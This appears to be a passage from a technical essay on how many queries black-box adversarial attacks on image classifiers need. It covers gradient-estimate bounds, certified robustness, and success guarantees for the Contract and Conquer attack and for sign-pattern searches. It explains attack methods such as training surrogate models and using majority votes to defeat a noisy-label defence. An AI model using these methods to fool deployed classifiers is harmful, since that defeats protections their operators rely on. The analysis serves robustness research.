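The n/d formula for gradient estimates fits the attacker's problem better, because it describes how well an attack can align with the gradient, not how close it gets to a function's minimum. For a flat boundary that could face any direction, it implies that a typical ResNet-50 image at an l2 radius of 5 needs about 4,200 directions. The Square Attack's median is about 170 queries. It can need fewer than the formula implies because ResNet-50 isn't typical of models with such boundaries, and square patches suit its gradients. A closer boundary probably doesn't explain the difference. The boundary would have to be about 0.17 away instead of the assumed 0.84, and a white-box attack that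 minimises the perturbation averaged 1.51 on the same architecture.

The minimum for the same network can therefore range from about zero to thousands of queries, depending on the family. The attacker has good surrogates if the family consists of similar trained models, but has to ignore what real gradients look like if it consists of all possible directions.

### Counting only known attacks

The second repair is to take the minimum over published attacks, as in the upper-limit view of query counts. This excludes the stored-answer program, because nobody can write it without first finding the adversarial example.

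The lowest query count among known attacks depends on the date, since it falls whenever someone publishes an attack that needs fewer queries. It also depends on who is counting, because an attacker may have a better method that they haven't published.

Rogaway's explicit conversions suggest a way to compare two models without listing the known attacks. Suppose a defence gives the wrong label to each query with 5% probability, independently each time. An attacker can send every query nine times and take the majority label, which is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. Any label-only attack that takes 1,000 queries on the undefended model then works on the defended one with 9,000, and the noise disrupts it at most about 3% of the time.

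This conversion also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It shows that the defence multiplies the number of queries such an attack needs by at most nine, but not how many queries the attack needs against the undefended model. The conversion fails for defences whose labels become close to coin flips near the boundary, because the majority of nine such labels is still unreliable.

### When no adversarial example exists

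A classifier may have no adversarial example within the allowed radius of a given image, whereas every hash function has collisions. In that case every attack fails, whatever its algorithm, settings, prior or seed, and the count equals the query limit L.

A certificate is a proof that this is the case. In the simplest kind, let w be half the gap between the highest score and the second highest, and let γ be the most that any score can change per unit of distance. Within a distance of r, the highest score falls by at most γr and any other rises by at most γr, so the label can't change if

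**r < w/γ**

For example, if the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.1 and γ is 20, w is 0.4 and the image is safe within a radius of 0.02. If the inequality doesn't hold, an adversarial example may or may not exist. Stronger methods include randomized smoothing, which combines the model's answers on many noisy copies of the input. Chistyakova and Pautov note in *Contract And Conquer* (2026) that certified models can be slow to run and less accurate, which limits their use.

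For one model and one image, the minimum over all attacks is therefore either one or infinite. Over many images, these minimums show only the share with no adversarial example, which is the model's true robust accuracy. Strangely, under Głuch and Urbanke's definition, a model that no attack can fool has a query complexity of zero, because half of the best possible result is zero, which the attacker achieves without any queries.

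Certificates also affect the average count. If they cover 30% of images and the query limit is 10,000, the mean over all images is at least 3,000 for every attack. The 30% is a property of the model, but the minimum of 3,000 rises with the query limit.

### Guarantees that a particular attack will succeed

Some papers prove an upper bound on the number of steps an attack needs to succeed. Such a bound can't show that a model is hard to break.

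Chistyakova and Pautov's attack, Contract and Conquer, has such a guarantee. It works in rounds:

1. Train a small surrogate on images labelled by the target, starting with 300 images that include the original.
2. Use a white-box attack to find an adversarial example for the surrogate.
3. Send it to the target. If it fools the target, stop.
4. Otherwise add it to the training set with the target's label, shrink the search region around it, and start a new round.

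Each new region is so small that the distance between consecutive candidates shrinks by at least a factor t, which is slightly below 1. Let r be the starting radius, and let w and γ now describe the surrogate, with w the smallest half-gap on its training images. The attack succeeds after about

**ln(rγ/w) / ln(1/t)**

rounds. By then, two consecutive candidates are less than w/γ apart. The surrogate must give both the same label, by the inequality behind the simple certificate. The later candidate fools the surrogate, so this label is wrong. But the earlier candidate is in the training set, so the surrogate's label for it is the target's own label. The earlier candidate had therefore already fooled the target.

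The guarantee assumes that the white-box attack finds an adversarial example for the surrogate in every round, however small the region becomes. If the target has no adversarial example within the starting radius, this assumption must fail in some round, because otherwise the theorem would imply that one exists. An attacker therefore can't know beforehand that the guarantee applies to their target.

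The guarantee can also require more rounds than a practical query budget allows. Chistyakova and Pautov used r = 0.125 and t = 0.99. With those values, if γ were 100 and w were 0.25, the guarantee would need about 390 rounds, or about 690 queries including the first 300 labels. Their experiments limited the attack to 500 queries, or 300 in one setting, and it averaged between 291 and 490. These averages mostly reflect the limit, because after a success the attack uses its remaining queries to look for a smaller perturbation.

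Liu and colleagues proved a much looser guarantee for searches over sign patterns, such as RayS. If an attacker draws m random patterns in d dimensions, at least one of them has a cosine of ζ or more with the gradient, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

**m ≥ ln(1/δ) · e^(C·d·ζ²)**

where C is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), a cosine of 0.1 and a probability of 50%, this is about 1.5 × 10¹³ patterns, even with C = 1. Liu and colleagues note that practical attacks need much less, because getting the signs right for the 20% to 30% of values with the largest gradients is enough to fool these models on over 70% of images.

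The number is so large because the theorem relies on a single pattern being good by chance. For an attack that combines the answers to its queries, as Sign-OPT does, the formula for estimates from signs gives an average cosine of about 0.1 after 48 one-query tests.
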